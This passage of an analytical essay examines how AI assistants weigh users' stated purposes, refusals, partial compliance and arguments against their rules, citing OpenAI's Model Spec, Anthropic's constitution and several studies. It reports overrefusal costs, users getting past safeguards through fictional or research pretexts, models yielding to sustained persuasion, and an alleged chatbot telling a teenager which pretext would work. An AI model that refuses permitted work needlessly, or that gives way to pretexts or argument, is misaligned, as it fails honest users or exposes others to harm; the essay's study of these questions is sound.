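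The chatbot's reply, which GPT-4o had written in advance, took one of five forms:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with an explanation
- a refusal that offered related information instead
- *partial compliance*, which gave general information without actionable details
- a full answer

Participants then rated the reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and how frustrating it was.

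The motive made almost no difference to the ratings, which depended most on whether the reply matched the participant's expectations. Participants liked full answers best, even when they were playing someone malicious. Partial answers came next, lowering ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction by less than half as much as flat refusals did. Explaining a refusal helped somewhat, particularly with transparency, but not as much as giving a partial answer.

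Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that they used partial compliance less often than other kinds of refusal. They also tested six reward models, which score answers during training. These often ranked partial compliance below every other kind of refusal, which may help explain why assistants rarely offered it. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which scores helpfulness separately, is one attempt to change this incentive.

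The study is useful evidence of what honest users lose through refusals, but it can't show when an assistant should refuse. Participants pretending to have bad motives also preferred to get what they asked for, and that is no reason to give it to them. The participants were also only playing roles, and a real novelist with a deadline may care more about a missing scene than someone pretending to be one.

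Zheng and colleagues also made the partial answers deliberately vague and didn't say that anything was missing, so some participants may have liked them because they didn't notice the refusal. Such an answer could mislead a historian just as a translation with unmarked gaps could. OpenAI wants its assistant to be explicit when it can't fulfil an instruction. A partial answer marked as incomplete might be a little less popular than the ones in this study, but it would still give an honest user more than a flat refusal does and let them look elsewhere for the rest.

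### What the principle of charity settles

Philosophers have a *principle of charity* for interpreting other people. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist working out an unknown language. He argued that if a translation attributes obviously absurd beliefs to the speakers, the translation is more likely to be wrong than the speakers are to be so foolish. Donald Davidson developed the idea in the 1970s, arguing that an interpreter has to assume that people are mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, because otherwise the interpreter could not work out what they mean.

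When a programmer asks how to kill a process, an assistant applies the principle of charity by explaining how to stop a program. The principle also supports treating a quotation as a quotation and a story as a story, because those readings usually make the best sense of what the person wrote.

But charity in this sense only requires interpreting people as sensible, and a thief who asks for a convincing phishing email has made a sensible request. OpenAI's assumption of positive intent goes further than Quine or Davidson did, so it needs its own justification, such as that most people who ask are probably honest and that suspecting them does harm.

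Even when an assistant reads a user's intent generously and correctly, it still has to decide what to supply. A novelist writing about a poisoner may be sincere, but a working recipe would still be dangerous once the book was published. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The assistant should accept that the user just wants the claim paid, decline to help with the forgery, and offer help with an appeal or with contacting the hospital's billing department.

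### When people copy a trusted frame

The main objection to charity is that people who don't deserve trust will use any frame that earns it. If an assistant gives shopkeepers a list of shoplifting methods, thieves will say they own shops. Gligorić and colleagues themselves warn that harmful posts could escape moderation by taking the form of counterspeech. As more people copy a frame, it becomes weaker evidence that the user is honest.

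How much a false claim matters depends on what the impostor gets from it. A thief who pretends to own a shop gets an answer for shopkeepers that lists common methods of theft but doesn't explain how to carry them out. Someone who pretends to be a teacher discussing propaganda gets a short quotation and a criticism of it. In these cases the frame limits the answer, so the impostor gains fairly little by lying. By contrast, someone who pretends to be a novelist and receives a complete phishing email gets everything they wanted. Charity is therefore much safer when an answer that satisfies an honest user is of little use to a dishonest one.

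OpenAI addresses the remaining misuse by enforcing its usage policies, which forbid activities such as scamming. It may take action against the accounts of people who break them. This has an advantage over relying on the assistant alone, because a company can look for patterns across many conversations. Forty requests in an afternoon for stories containing a phishing email, each naming a different bank, are much stronger evidence of misuse than one such request.

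Enforcement has drawbacks too. It usually comes after the user has received the answer, and a banned user may be able to open another account. When a business builds a product on OpenAI's models, the account belongs to the business, but the person misusing the product may be one of its customers. Developers who let people download a model and run it on their own computers have no account to suspend.

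These drawbacks are tolerable for shoplifting because the methods are widely known, a shop can recover from the theft, and refusing every shopkeeper would do more harm than good. For weapons capable of mass casualties, OpenAI doesn't rely on enforcement alone, and its rule on restricted content applies however sincere the user seems. Phishing is a harder case that falls between the two. OpenAI leaves much of the scam problem to enforcement, but a finished phishing email is ready to send, and a bank's customers could lose their savings before anyone reviews the user's account.

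## The case for reading the user's purpose

In an example from OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, a user says they have lost their job and can't pay the rent, then asks where to buy a rope. A list of hardware shops is harmless, so an assistant that judges only the content of its answer has no reason to hesitate. Nor does an assistant that reads the request charitably, since it will assume the user needs rope for an ordinary purpose. OpenAI wants the assistant to notice that the two sentences together suggest the user may be at risk of suicide, express concern for their safety and point them to people who can help.

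The argument for reading a user's purpose is that the same answer can be useful to one person and dangerous when given to another, and conversations often contain evidence about which person is asking. A locksmith teaching an evening class will explain how a common lock works. If one student then asks about the lock on his ex-wife's door, the locksmith should stop helping him, even though the explanation would be the same.

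### Stated intent and harmless facts

The Model Spec's clearest rule about purpose is that the assistant should refuse to help people who indicate that they intend to do something illicit, even with information it would provide in another context. It illustrates this with a pair of examples about a spherical bomb, in which the information is only the school formula for the volume of a sphere, 4/3 × π × *r*³.

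OpenAI also rejects a compromise in which the assistant says it can't help with a bomb but gives the volume in case the user is only asking about spheres. It says this reply denies the intent but helps anyway.

A user who is refused can still do the calculation with a calculator, but OpenAI's objection to endorsing the plan applies whether or not the assistant's help makes a difference. The assistant also has good reason to believe the announcement, because people seldom claim a bad purpose they don't have. Suppose 10,000 people ask about a dangerous subject and 100 of them mean harm. If 10 of those 100 say so, and 5 of the other 9,900 say the same thing as a joke or to test the assistant, then two-thirds of the people who announce a harmful purpose have one, compared with 1% of everyone who asks.

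The rule catches only careless people, but an assistant that learns something about a user's purpose can do more than refuse. When someone writes that they want to shoot somebody but doesn't ask for anything, OpenAI prefers that the assistant encourage them to talk to a friend or a professional rather than just refuse.

### What a claimed purpose is worth

A claim to have a good purpose is much weaker evidence, because it is easy to make and may get the user more help. If 20% of the honest people and 20% of the harmful ones in the same group of 10,000 say they are doing research, the claim comes from 1,980 honest people and 20 harmful ones. The share who mean harm is still 1%, so the assistant has learned nothing from the claim, even though nearly everyone who makes it is harmless.

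Now suppose the assistant starts answering only people who cite research, and all 100 harmful users find this out and start citing it. The people citing research now include 1,980 honest users and 100 harmful ones. The share who mean harm has risen to 4.8%, so citing research has become weak evidence of bad intent.

Bayes' rule gives the same result. It multiplies the initial odds that a user means harm (1 to 99) by how many times likelier a harmful user is to make the claim than an honest one. At first the multiplier is 1, because both groups make the claim equally often. Once every harmful user makes the claim but only a fifth of honest users do, the multiplier is 5 and the odds are 5 to 99.

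Whether the assistant should answer also depends on the stakes. Let *b* be the benefit of answering one honest user and *h* the harm from answering one user who misuses the answer. Answering everyone who makes the claim is worthwhile if

(honest users) × *b* > (harmful users) × *h*

This means that *h* must be less than *b* multiplied by the number of honest users for each harmful one.

| Who cites research | Honest users | Harmful users | Share who mean harm | Answering pays if *h* is below |
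|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of both groups | 1,980 | 20 | 1.0% | 99 × *b* |
| 20% of honest users, all harmful users | 1,980 | 100 | 4.8% | 19.8 × *b* |
| Everyone | 9,900 | 100 | 1.0% | 99 × *b* |

In the last row, the honest users also learn which words get an answer. The threshold returns to 99, but the rule no longer excludes anyone, so all 100 harmful users get answers, as they would without the rule.

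Nobody knows the true numbers for any subject, and a developer who lowered the assumed share of harmful users from 1% to 0.1% could justify answering far more. The calculation is more useful for showing how a rule changes which people it applies to. A study of past conversations might correctly find that people who cite research are as trustworthy as everyone else, but that would stop being true soon after a developer relied on it.

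The content of the answer still matters when the assistant reads the user's purpose. Suppose a full answer could do 80 times as much harm when given to a malicious user as it does good when given to a legitimate one. That ratio is too high for the assistant to give the full answer to the group in the second row. If leaving out operational detail removes 90% of the harm and 20% of the benefit, the ratio falls to 10, and the assistant can give this safe completion to everyone in the group.

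In economics, *cheap talk* is a message that costs nothing to send and that the receiver can't check. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed it in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their best-known example, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and a receiver who doesn't know it chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to equal the number, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would exaggerate, so exact reports aren't credible. The sender can credibly say only which range the number falls in, and the ranges get wider as the gap between what the two want grows. When the sender wants the action to be 0.1 higher than the number, the most informative credible message is whether the number is above or below 0.3. When the gap reaches 0.25, the receiver can learn nothing from any message.

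An honest user wants the assistant to understand the request correctly, so the two have the same or nearly the same interests, and what the user says is informative. A thief wants the assistant to believe in an innocent purpose whatever the truth is, so their interests are as far apart as they can be. The assistant has a harder job than the receiver in Crawford and Sobel's model, who knows how far the sender's interests differ from the receiver's own. The assistant can't tell the thief from the honest user, so the thief's lies also make the honest user's claim less credible.

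### Asking users what the answer is for

The October 2025 Model Spec forbids an assistant from asking about a user's unclear purpose if the reason for asking is to decide whether to refuse. In the sphere example, asking whether the user really intends to build the bomb counts as a violation.

Research on clarifying questions seems at first to conflict with this rule, because it suggests that a few well-chosen questions can help a great deal. In *Clarify When Necessary* (2023), Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi tested language models on ambiguous questions, translations and similar tasks. When a system could ask for clarification on only a tenth of the examples, choosing those where it was least sure what the user meant improved its results twice as much as choosing at random.

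Clarifying questions are useful when the user wants the system to understand the request. They are less useful for finding out whether someone means harm, because the people they should catch have a reason to lie, and everyone else faces a delay and an implied accusation. The assistant would still learn something from the few people with harmful intent who were careless enough to answer truthfully. It could also press for details that are harder to make up, as an insurance investigator does, but few people would want to use an assistant that did this routinely.

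The ban still allows the assistant to ask about purpose for other reasons. In an example about privacy, a user wants a mayor's personal mobile number. In the approved reply, the assistant refuses to give it, then offers to help the user reach the mayor through official channels if they say what they want to discuss. No answer will get them the private number, so they have no reason to lie. An assistant could likewise ask a novelist which character's point of view a scene takes, and learn that the story needs only two lines of a phishing email.

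In its October 2026 revision, OpenAI tells the model to ask for clarification when needed or offer safer alternatives, according to Mowshowitz. He describes this as part of a longer discussion of how to follow both the letter and the spirit of instructions. Doing so mainly requires finding out what users want, and most users are glad to explain.

### Signals that are harder to fake

A signal of good purpose can remain useful if it is much harder for a dishonest person to produce than for an honest one. For example, a hospital researcher already has proof of employment, but an impostor would have to forge it.

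Developers now use such checks for some of their more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 7, 2026 describes two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved computer-security defenders to find and fix weaknesses during "explicitly authorized engagements". Most defensive work starts with Blue. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes the company's announcements, reports a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Rosalind Research, a life sciences model released in October 2026. OpenAI has to approve both the organisation and each user, and approval for the less advanced Rosalind Discovery isn't enough.

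Suppose that OpenAI approves 1,000 honest people for such a programme and lets in 2 impostors. There are then 500 honest users for each harmful one, so answering is worthwhile as long as one misuse does less than 500 times as much harm as one honest use does good. If OpenAI relied instead on an unverified claim that every impostor had learned to make, the limit would be only 19.8 times.

Verification excludes many independent researchers, students and hobbyists who have no employer to vouch for them, as well as novelists, whom no institution certifies. It also establishes who someone is and where they work, but their purpose can change from one day to the next. An approved engineer may have a grudge against a former employer, or lose control of an account to someone else. So a developer still has reason to pay attention to what verified users ask for.

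Some evidence about the user's purpose comes from the business that built a product on the model. If a bank sets up an assistant for its fraud team, the bank's instructions describe that setting before any employee uses it. An employee could still misuse the assistant, but a stranger can't get the same treatment by claiming to work there.

### How purpose shows over several turns

A long conversation is also harder to fake than an opening sentence, though much easier to fake than a job. If a user says they are designing phishing awareness training for a company's staff, an assistant can look at whether their later questions fit that project. A trainer will probably want to know how to measure whether staff report suspicious emails, how often to repeat the exercise and what to say to someone who clicked. If the user never mentions the staff again and starts asking about the customers of a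 bank they don't work for, their questions no longer fit the stated project.

The assistant can also compare the details a user asks for with those the project needs. A thriller writer may need to know that a poison acts slowly and that a doctor could mistake its effects for illness, because the plot depends on both. The plot would rarely depend on an accurate dose, since readers won't check it. When a user keeps returning to a detail that matters only outside the story, the story no longer explains the request well.

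An assistant that follows the whole conversation can catch some users who split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests, whom it would miss if it rated each prompt separately. It can also help honest users. A nurse who has spent twenty minutes discussing a ward's procedures has given better evidence of a professional purpose than someone who only claims to be a nurse, and probably shouldn't get a lecture about overdoses.

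But honest conversations also wander, because novelists research far more than they use and curious people ask questions that no project requires. A request that goes beyond the user's stated purpose should therefore count for more when the extra detail would be dangerous than when it would only be surprising. A patient wrongdoer can also keep every request consistent with a false project, and language models have made it easy to write a convincing background for one.

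OpenAI notes that when a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the system shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant parts. Users may not know which messages the system has removed. A threat in the first message could be gone by the time the user sends the request that makes it important, and so could a sincere explanation.

Looking beyond a single conversation gives the assistant more evidence but makes its mistakes more intrusive. A person who once asked about a relative's overdose might reasonably object if that question made an assistant suspicious of them months later. Under the October 2026 Model Spec, as Mowshowitz describes it, the model should use such context without overgeneralising from it or letting it override the details of a request. OpenAI also warns in the revised text that a model undermines a person's agency when it "privately decides"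 what they really want. The warning is about paternalism in general, but it applies equally to an assistant that decides on little evidence that a novelist asking about poison intends to use it.

### Training a classifier to state the purpose

Many developers run a separate model, called a *safety classifier*, alongside the assistant to label user prompts as safe or harmful. Most classifiers go straight from the prompt to the label. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) tested whether a classifier does better if it also has to write down what the user is trying to achieve.

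The prompts came from an existing safety dataset and were limited to those that were hard for a group of earlier classifiers to label, with an estimated probability of harm between 35% and 65%. The original dataset marked about 70% of these as adversarial. For each prompt, annotators wrote one sentence describing the user's purpose and judged whether that purpose was harmful. This produced 1,724 annotations of 1,275 prompts, a small fraction of what developers usually use to train a classifier.

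Ferrao and colleagues used the annotations to train small open models in several ways and tested them on five outside benchmarks. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the model flags. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.749 without this training and 0.792 after learning to reproduce the annotators' descriptions and labels.

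The best results came from reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote out its reasoning, then the user's purpose, then a label. One version rewarded the model for a correct label in the right format. A second version also rewarded it for describing the purpose faithfully, which another model judged by comparing the description with the annotator's. The second version multiplied these scores, as in safe-completion training, so a wrong label received no reward however good the description was.

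| Benchmark | What it mainly covers | F1, rewarded for the label | F1, rewarded for label and purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | Adversarial prompts | 0.871 | 0.863 |
| XSTest | Excessive caution about harmless prompts | 0.904 | 0.958 |
| AEGIS 2.0 | A broad range of safety categories | 0.833 | 0.808 |
| ToxicChat | Real conversations between users and AI | 0.685 | 0.743 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Categories used in commercial moderation | 0.798 | 0.809 |
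| Average | | 0.818 | 0.836 |

The second version had the highest average of any system tested. GPT-5.4, which is much larger but had no special training for the task, averaged 0.815, and the best dedicated classifier averaged 0.809.

Rewarding a faithful description helped most on real conversations and on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but it slightly lowered the score on the benchmark of adversarial prompts. The comparison is therefore better evidence that reading the user's purpose helps honest users than that it exposes pretexts. But both versions had to state a purpose, so the comparison can't show how much that requirement alone helped against pretexts.

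The errors of the simpler model, which had only learned to imitate the annotators, show why pretexts are difficult. It made 205 errors on the adversarial benchmark, and 69% of them were harmful prompts that it labelled safe. Often its description of the purpose repeated the cover story. On ToxicChat, many of its errors were harmless requests that it flagged because of an alarming word. In a few of these cases, it described the innocent purpose almost exactly as the best model did and still labelled the prompt harmful, so a model can evidently identify a purpose without using it to judge the prompt. About 30% of the simpler model's errors remained after all three stronger training methods that Ferrao and colleagues compared.

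"True" intent in this study means what an annotator inferred from a single prompt, without being able to ask the person who wrote it. When two annotators judged the same prompt, they agreed moderately on whether it was harmful (0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A classifier trained to match them will tend to accept any pretext that fooled them. Ferrao and colleagues tested only single prompts, so we can't tell from the results whether a model would notice a purpose that emerges over ten messages, or whether an assistant would invent an innocent purpose for a user who had stated none.

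### When distress shows through a story

Most worries about fictional frames are about users exploiting them to harm somebody else, but a frame can also hide that the user is in danger. Someone may start a roleplay sincerely and gradually give the character their own troubles, perhaps because that is easier than talking about them directly. An assistant that judges each reply only as fiction may write a good next scene and miss that the user needs help.

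Telos' *The Oldest Failure Mode in Chatbot Safety Still Isn't Fixed* describes a small test of this from May 2026. Telos, an independent research lab, put 12 models through the same five-turn roleplay, ten times each. The user began inside the fiction and then gave increasingly strong signs that the situation was real. Telos scored every turn and combined the scores into one number from 0 to 1, where 1 meant none of the failures it was looking for had appeared.

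Three Claude models from Anthropic scored 1.000 and a fourth scored 0.956. Three OpenAI models scored between 0.516 and 0.669, and their behaviour varied between runs. The other five, which included GPT-4.1, Grok-4 and two Gemini 2.5 models, scored 0.337 or less and mostly stayed in the roleplay. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lowest, at 0.065.

This is weak evidence about how the models behave in general. Repeating one scenario ten times shows how consistently a model handles that scenario, and Telos cautions against extrapolating to others. It also notes that a model can score 1.000 while doing something wrong that the test doesn't measure. Breaking character too readily would be one such fault. Telos describes no matching roleplay in which the distress belongs only to the character, so a model that abandoned every sad story could have scored just as well. A useful follow-up would include both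 kinds of story and score models on telling them apart.

Fictional framing also features in a lawsuit against OpenAI. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in a California court over the death of their son Adam, who died by suicide that April, aged 16. They allege that ChatGPT told him it could provide information about suicide for writing or world-building, and that he then obtained such information by saying it was for a story. Much of the complaint concerns other matters, including the allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family.

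OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court reply. It argued that he had misused ChatGPT and got around its safeguards, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. No court had ruled on the allegations by then.

If the allegation about writing is correct, the user's claim to be writing a story was worthless as evidence, because the assistant had told the user which claim would work. The same problem arises whenever an assistant refuses a request and then lists the purposes for which it would have agreed. Explaining a refusal is usually considerate, but the assistant should use the explanation to offer a different kind of help, such as someone to talk to, and not to name a purpose for which it would grant the original request.

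OpenAI's December 2025 rules for teenage users require the assistant to refuse immersive roleplay involving self-harm. When a risk seems credible, the assistant should intervene early, offer safer alternatives and encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult. For users of any age, the October 2025 Model Spec requires a supportive, safety-minded response whenever the context strongly suggests a credible risk to the user's life, even if the user hasn't said so explicitly.

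## When the user debates the assistant's own rules

When an assistant refuses to write a phishing email, the user may start talking about the rule it followed. They may want to understand the rule, criticise it, hear the assistant admit that it is flawed, or get the assistant to set it aside and write the email. People often want several of these things at once, and a single message can ask for all of them.

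An assistant can explain a rule, and even agree that it is flawed, while still following it. Similarly, a pharmacist might tell a customer that the law requiring a prescription for some mild medicine makes little sense, and still ask for the prescription. Her opinion of the law is separate from her decision to follow it, and the customer learns more from hearing her honest opinion than from hearing her recite the law.

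An assistant that treats all criticism of its rules as an attempt to get around them will refuse to discuss a subject of public interest with a journalist or a philosophy student. But if it complies whenever it loses an argument, anyone who argues well enough can get it to break those rules.

### OpenAI's rule about arguments

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells the assistant not to let lower-authority content influence how it interprets higher-level rules. A user's message ranks below the root rules, so a user can't change how those rules apply by giving a command, warning that thousands of people will die, or offering a clever reading of the Model Spec. The assistant should also generally decline to argue about how a higher-level rule applies to what it is currently doing. OpenAI's notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates mention no change to this clause, which predates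 the new version of October 29, 2026.

The clause also covers the assistant's own earlier messages. If the assistant has agreed that a restriction is too broad, the user can't use that agreement to oblige it to make an exception. An assistant that follows the clause can therefore concede a point candidly without committing itself to anything.

The clause covers only the assistant's current behaviour, so the assistant can still discuss whether a rule is a good one. In the same document, OpenAI commits to letting people see the important rules and the reasons for them. Nobody has to win an argument to change a default. For example, OpenAI says that a user's request to be roasted generally outranks the default against abuse.

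Separating arguments from facts is harder. Someone who mentions that they run a shop gets a different answer about shoplifting, so a user whose arguments fail can invent a fact like that. The two still differ because the guidance on shoplifting already takes into account whether someone is trying to prevent theft, whereas a user who argues that the guidance is incoherent wants the assistant to replace it. The clause covers the argument but doesn't help the assistant decide whether the user really runs a shop.

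OpenAI wants models to follow this chain of command even in cases where some people disagree with the result. It reasons that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. That is a good reason not to give a model a mission of its own, but a weaker defence of the root rules, since OpenAI already made moral judgements when it wrote them.

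### Anthropic's reasons and firm rules

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution of more than 20,000 words on the intended values and behaviour of its Claude models. Its main author, Amanda Askell, told two legal scholars on the podcast *Scaling Laws* that Claude itself is almost the primary audience, because Anthropic uses the text throughout training (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for people to read.

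Askell usually prefers judgement to rules because of what a rule may teach a model about itself. Suppose developers train a model to give the same list of resources to anyone in distress. The list will sometimes be useless, such as when the person lives in another country. A model trained to give it anyway may learn that it is the kind of entity that follows simple rules instead of caring about the person, and Askell worries that this trait would carry over badly to other situations.

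Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution, gave a talk about it at Yale Law School, speaking only for himself. He says Anthropic explains its reasons at length partly because a model that understands an instruction's purpose applies it more sensibly in new cases. Anthropic also hopes that Claude will not only obey its instructions but also agree with the values behind them.

A short list of hard constraints is the exception. Carlsmith describes these as a filter that rules out some actions before Claude weighs anything else. They aren't goals for Claude to promote. Claude should not build a biological weapon even if doing so would prevent a hundred worse ones, so a user gains nothing by arguing that one weapon would save lives. That argument might succeed if Claude's goal were to minimise the number of such weapons.

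A filter works only if some permitted action is always available, and Anthropic assumes that refusing is always permitted. Carlsmith concedes that refusal can have bad consequences, for example if a model stops partway through important work. OpenAI makes a similar assumption when it tells the assistant to default to inaction if two root rules conflict.

Carlsmith also distinguishes between treating a constitution as law and treating it as a description of character. A model that treats it as law acts on what the document requires, so an argument that the requirement is unwise is irrelevant. Anthropic is trying instead to train a model that holds the values itself. This gives users more to argue with, because if Claude declines out of concern about harm, they can reply that declining will cause more harm. Carlsmith sees a related instability even in the hard constraints. The obvious reason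 not to build a biological weapon is that such weapons are terrible, but that reason can easily turn into a goal of preventing them by any means, including forbidden ones.

OpenAI exempts far more rules from argument than Anthropic does. Its root rules include respect for copyright, so the clause on arguments applies equally to refusing to print a song's lyrics and refusing to help with a biological weapon. Anthropic keeps its list of hard constraints short and limits it to flagrant cases. Claude relies on judgement for everything else, and a good argument can presumably change the outcome. Fewer users then run into a rule that allows no exceptions, but persuasive users with bad intentions have more opportunity to talk Claude into helping them. Askell says that relying on judgement seems to work better in practice, while Carlsmith calls the evidence behind such choices scanty and often non-public.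 Neither gives figures that would settle the matter.

### Why an unanswered argument proves little

In an ordinary discussion, being unable to answer an argument is some reason to think it is right. It is a much weaker reason when the other person wants a particular result and can keep trying arguments until one works.

Suppose 100 users dispute a rule, and the rule is wrong in 1 of their cases. The assistant can't refute that user's argument because it is sound. In the other 99 cases, each bad argument has a 5% chance of defeating the assistant. If every user offers one argument, the assistant loses about 6 disputes, and the rule is wrong in 1 of them, or about 17%. If every user can try 20 independent arguments, the chance that at least one bad argument succeeds rises from 5% to 64% in each of the 99 cases. The assistant then loses about 64 disputes, and the rule is still wrong in only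 1 of them, or less than 2%.

These numbers are invented, and real arguments aren't independent. But the assistant may be unable to tell how many arguments a user has tried in other conversations, so it can easily treat its failure to answer this one as stronger evidence than it is.

Philosophers call information about the reliability of one's own thinking *higher-order evidence*. David Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) describes a medical resident who makes a diagnosis and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. He has learned nothing new about the patient, but he should be less confident in the diagnosis until he has checked it. An assistant that becomes convinced it should break a serious rule is in a similar position, because it knows that people construct arguments to persuade it to do so. Askell similarly says that Anthropic's firm rules cover cases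 where being tempted to break one means that something has gone terribly wrong.

The resident may have been right. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Limits of Defeat* (2014) that it is hard to explain in a principled way why doubts about a person's reliability should undermine a conclusion the person reached by good reasoning. Her objection is less of a problem for a developer than for the resident, because the developer has to choose one policy for both the conversations in which the model reasons well and those in which it only seems to.

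Higher-order evidence gives the assistant a reason not to act on an argument, but no reason to call the argument bad. Gilbert Harman's *Thought* (1973) sets out a relevant puzzle of Saul Kripke's. If I know that something is true, then I know that any evidence against it is misleading, so it seems that I may ignore all such evidence from now on. This reasoning fails because new evidence can be strong enough that I no longer know the thing is true. An assistant that dismissed every objection because its rules are correct would be making the same mistake. When it has no answer to an objection, it can avoid this mistake by saying so and admitting that the rule may be wrong, while still following the rule.

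That may seem irrational, since a person who thinks an exception would be best usually ought to make it. Richard Holton defends it in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), where he describes a resolution as an intention that someone forms to withstand contrary inclinations they expect to have later. Someone who resolves to stop smoking expects to think, after a bad day, that one cigarette would do no harm. Reconsidering whenever that thought occurred would defeat the purpose of the resolution, so it can be rational not to. But a resolution made to resist an expected temptation gives much less reason to ignore a change that nobody foresaw. A user's claim that their case is special and urgent is among the easiest to foresee, so it can be rational for an assistant not to reconsider its rules in response.

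Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) raises a difficulty for commitments of this kind. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you have no reason to drink. If you can foresee this, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. The benefit comes from being committed, not from following through. Similarly, an assistant might grant that firmness is a good general policy and still see nothing to gain from refusing one particular user whose argument is sound.

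This difficulty is smaller for an AI model than for a person, because a model rarely makes an exception only once. Many copies of it run at once and respond in much the same way to the same message. If a model gives in to an argument in one conversation, it will probably give in to anyone who repeats it, including people who read the argument online and don't believe it.

### When the rule is wrong

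An assistant that holds firm to its rules also repeats any mistake in them whenever the same situation comes up, however well users explain the problem. Suppose someone finds an elderly neighbour unconscious and asks for the private phone number of the neighbour's daughter. OpenAI's root rule on privacy forbids supplying it, even if the number is online. The assistant should tell the user to call an ambulance, but it would also be good for the daughter to know. However, a violent former partner could tell the same story to get her number.

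The usual reply to such cases is that people can change the rules outside the conversation. A drafting team can compare many cases, consult experts and take its time, without a user waiting for a phishing email. OpenAI reports that it has made many changes in response to public feedback, which it gathers through forms, published criticism and organised consultations. In September 2025 it changed its preferred style of refusal to safe completion, without any user first having to persuade ChatGPT to break the old rule.

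Revision also makes the rules easier for outsiders to check. Askell regards herself as bound by the constitution's text, so if she came to think part of it was wrong, she couldn't quietly train Claude to behave differently. Anthropic would have to amend the text and publish it. If the company instead let Claude make exceptions whenever an argument convinced it, the rules Claude actually followed would gradually diverge from the published ones.

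Developers are probably also more likely to hear about wrongful refusals than wrongful exceptions, because people complain when they are wrongly refused, while a thief who talks an assistant into writing a phishing email keeps quiet. This gives developers some reason to err toward refusing, since they are more likely to find and correct those mistakes, although many people who are wrongly refused give up without complaining.

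A later change to the rule would not help the neighbour's daughter, who needs help tonight. OpenAI records updates to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025, and then none until August 2026. The developer may also take time to train models on the revised text, so a person with an urgent and justified request goes without help because of a rule that the developer may fix months later.

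People also have very unequal influence over revisions. Carlsmith says a very small number of people write these documents and Anthropic's decision process is fairly informal. He would like elected governments to have much more say, but points out that even full American democratic control would leave out most of the people affected. A criticism made in a chat doesn't necessarily reach anyone who could act on it, so an assistant that suggests sending feedback shouldn't imply that it will pass the message on itself.

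Developers could narrow this gap by studying the conversations where users dispute a rule and publishing what they decide about the difficult ones. Askell suggests a similar collection of cases, like a court's case law, that explains how Claude should have reasoned in each.

The reply answers the charge of dogmatism quite well, because the developer remains open to argument even if the assistant's behaviour doesn't change. It works best for mistakes that are common and can wait to be corrected. It does little for rare, urgent cases, where the best defence of firmness is that exceptions would do even more harm. That defence is much less convincing for song lyrics than for biological weapons, which is a good reason to keep the list of rules that users can't argue the assistant out of short.

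### How well models hold to their rules

A developer can write a rule about how a model should respond to users' arguments, but the model may not follow it. Guo and Wolfe tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering the text-based parts of the Model Spec, and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the responses. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. But the requests were simple, everyday ones, so these figures don't measure what happens when someone keeps arguing.

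In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026), models wrote an essay arguing against an established consensus in 6% of conversations at the first turn and in about 28% by the fifth. The count is cumulative, so it can't fall, and part of the increase may come from repeated requests rather than the quality of the arguments. A one-sided essay is also much less dangerous than working instructions for causing harm, and models may handle requests for the two differently. Still, some models evidently gave way under sustained pressure, so developers can't assume that a model will keep refusing.

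### A candid reply that keeps to the rule

Suppose an assistant has a rule against writing complete phishing emails, and a user argues that the rule is pointless because examples are all over the internet and security trainers need them. The assistant could reply:

> You're right that plenty of examples are online, so this rule probably doesn't stop a determined criminal, and it does get in the way of people who train staff. The best argument for it is that a new email written for a particular bank is more useful to a thief than an old one that filters already recognise. I'm not certain the rule draws the line in the right place, but I'll keep to it here even if I can't answer your next point. The company that trains me takes public feedback on its rules, and your point about trainers would be worth sending. I can help you plan the exercise now, or write the page that staff see after they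 click.

Here the assistant explains the rule, accepts the part of the criticism that is correct and says how confident it is. It would be dishonest to claim that the rule has no drawbacks, and no better to call it foolish just to placate the user. The assistant also says in advance that another good point won't change the outcome, so the user doesn't spend an hour arguing in the hope of getting the email. If the user enjoys the argument and wants to go on, the assistant can keep discussing the rule.

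### Describing, grading and improving a withheld answer

Some users stop arguing about the rule and ask about the answer they didn't get. They may ask what it would have contained, or ask the assistant to grade or improve their own attempt. Responding to these requests can sometimes give the user the answer itself.

Whether a description reveals the withheld content depends on why the assistant is withholding it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the full text of a children's book. The assistant declines but offers to summarize the plot, list the characters or analyze the themes. It refuses because the author has a right to the text, and a short summary leaves most of the text out. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous because of the information they contain, so a sufficiently detailed summary is as dangerous as the original.

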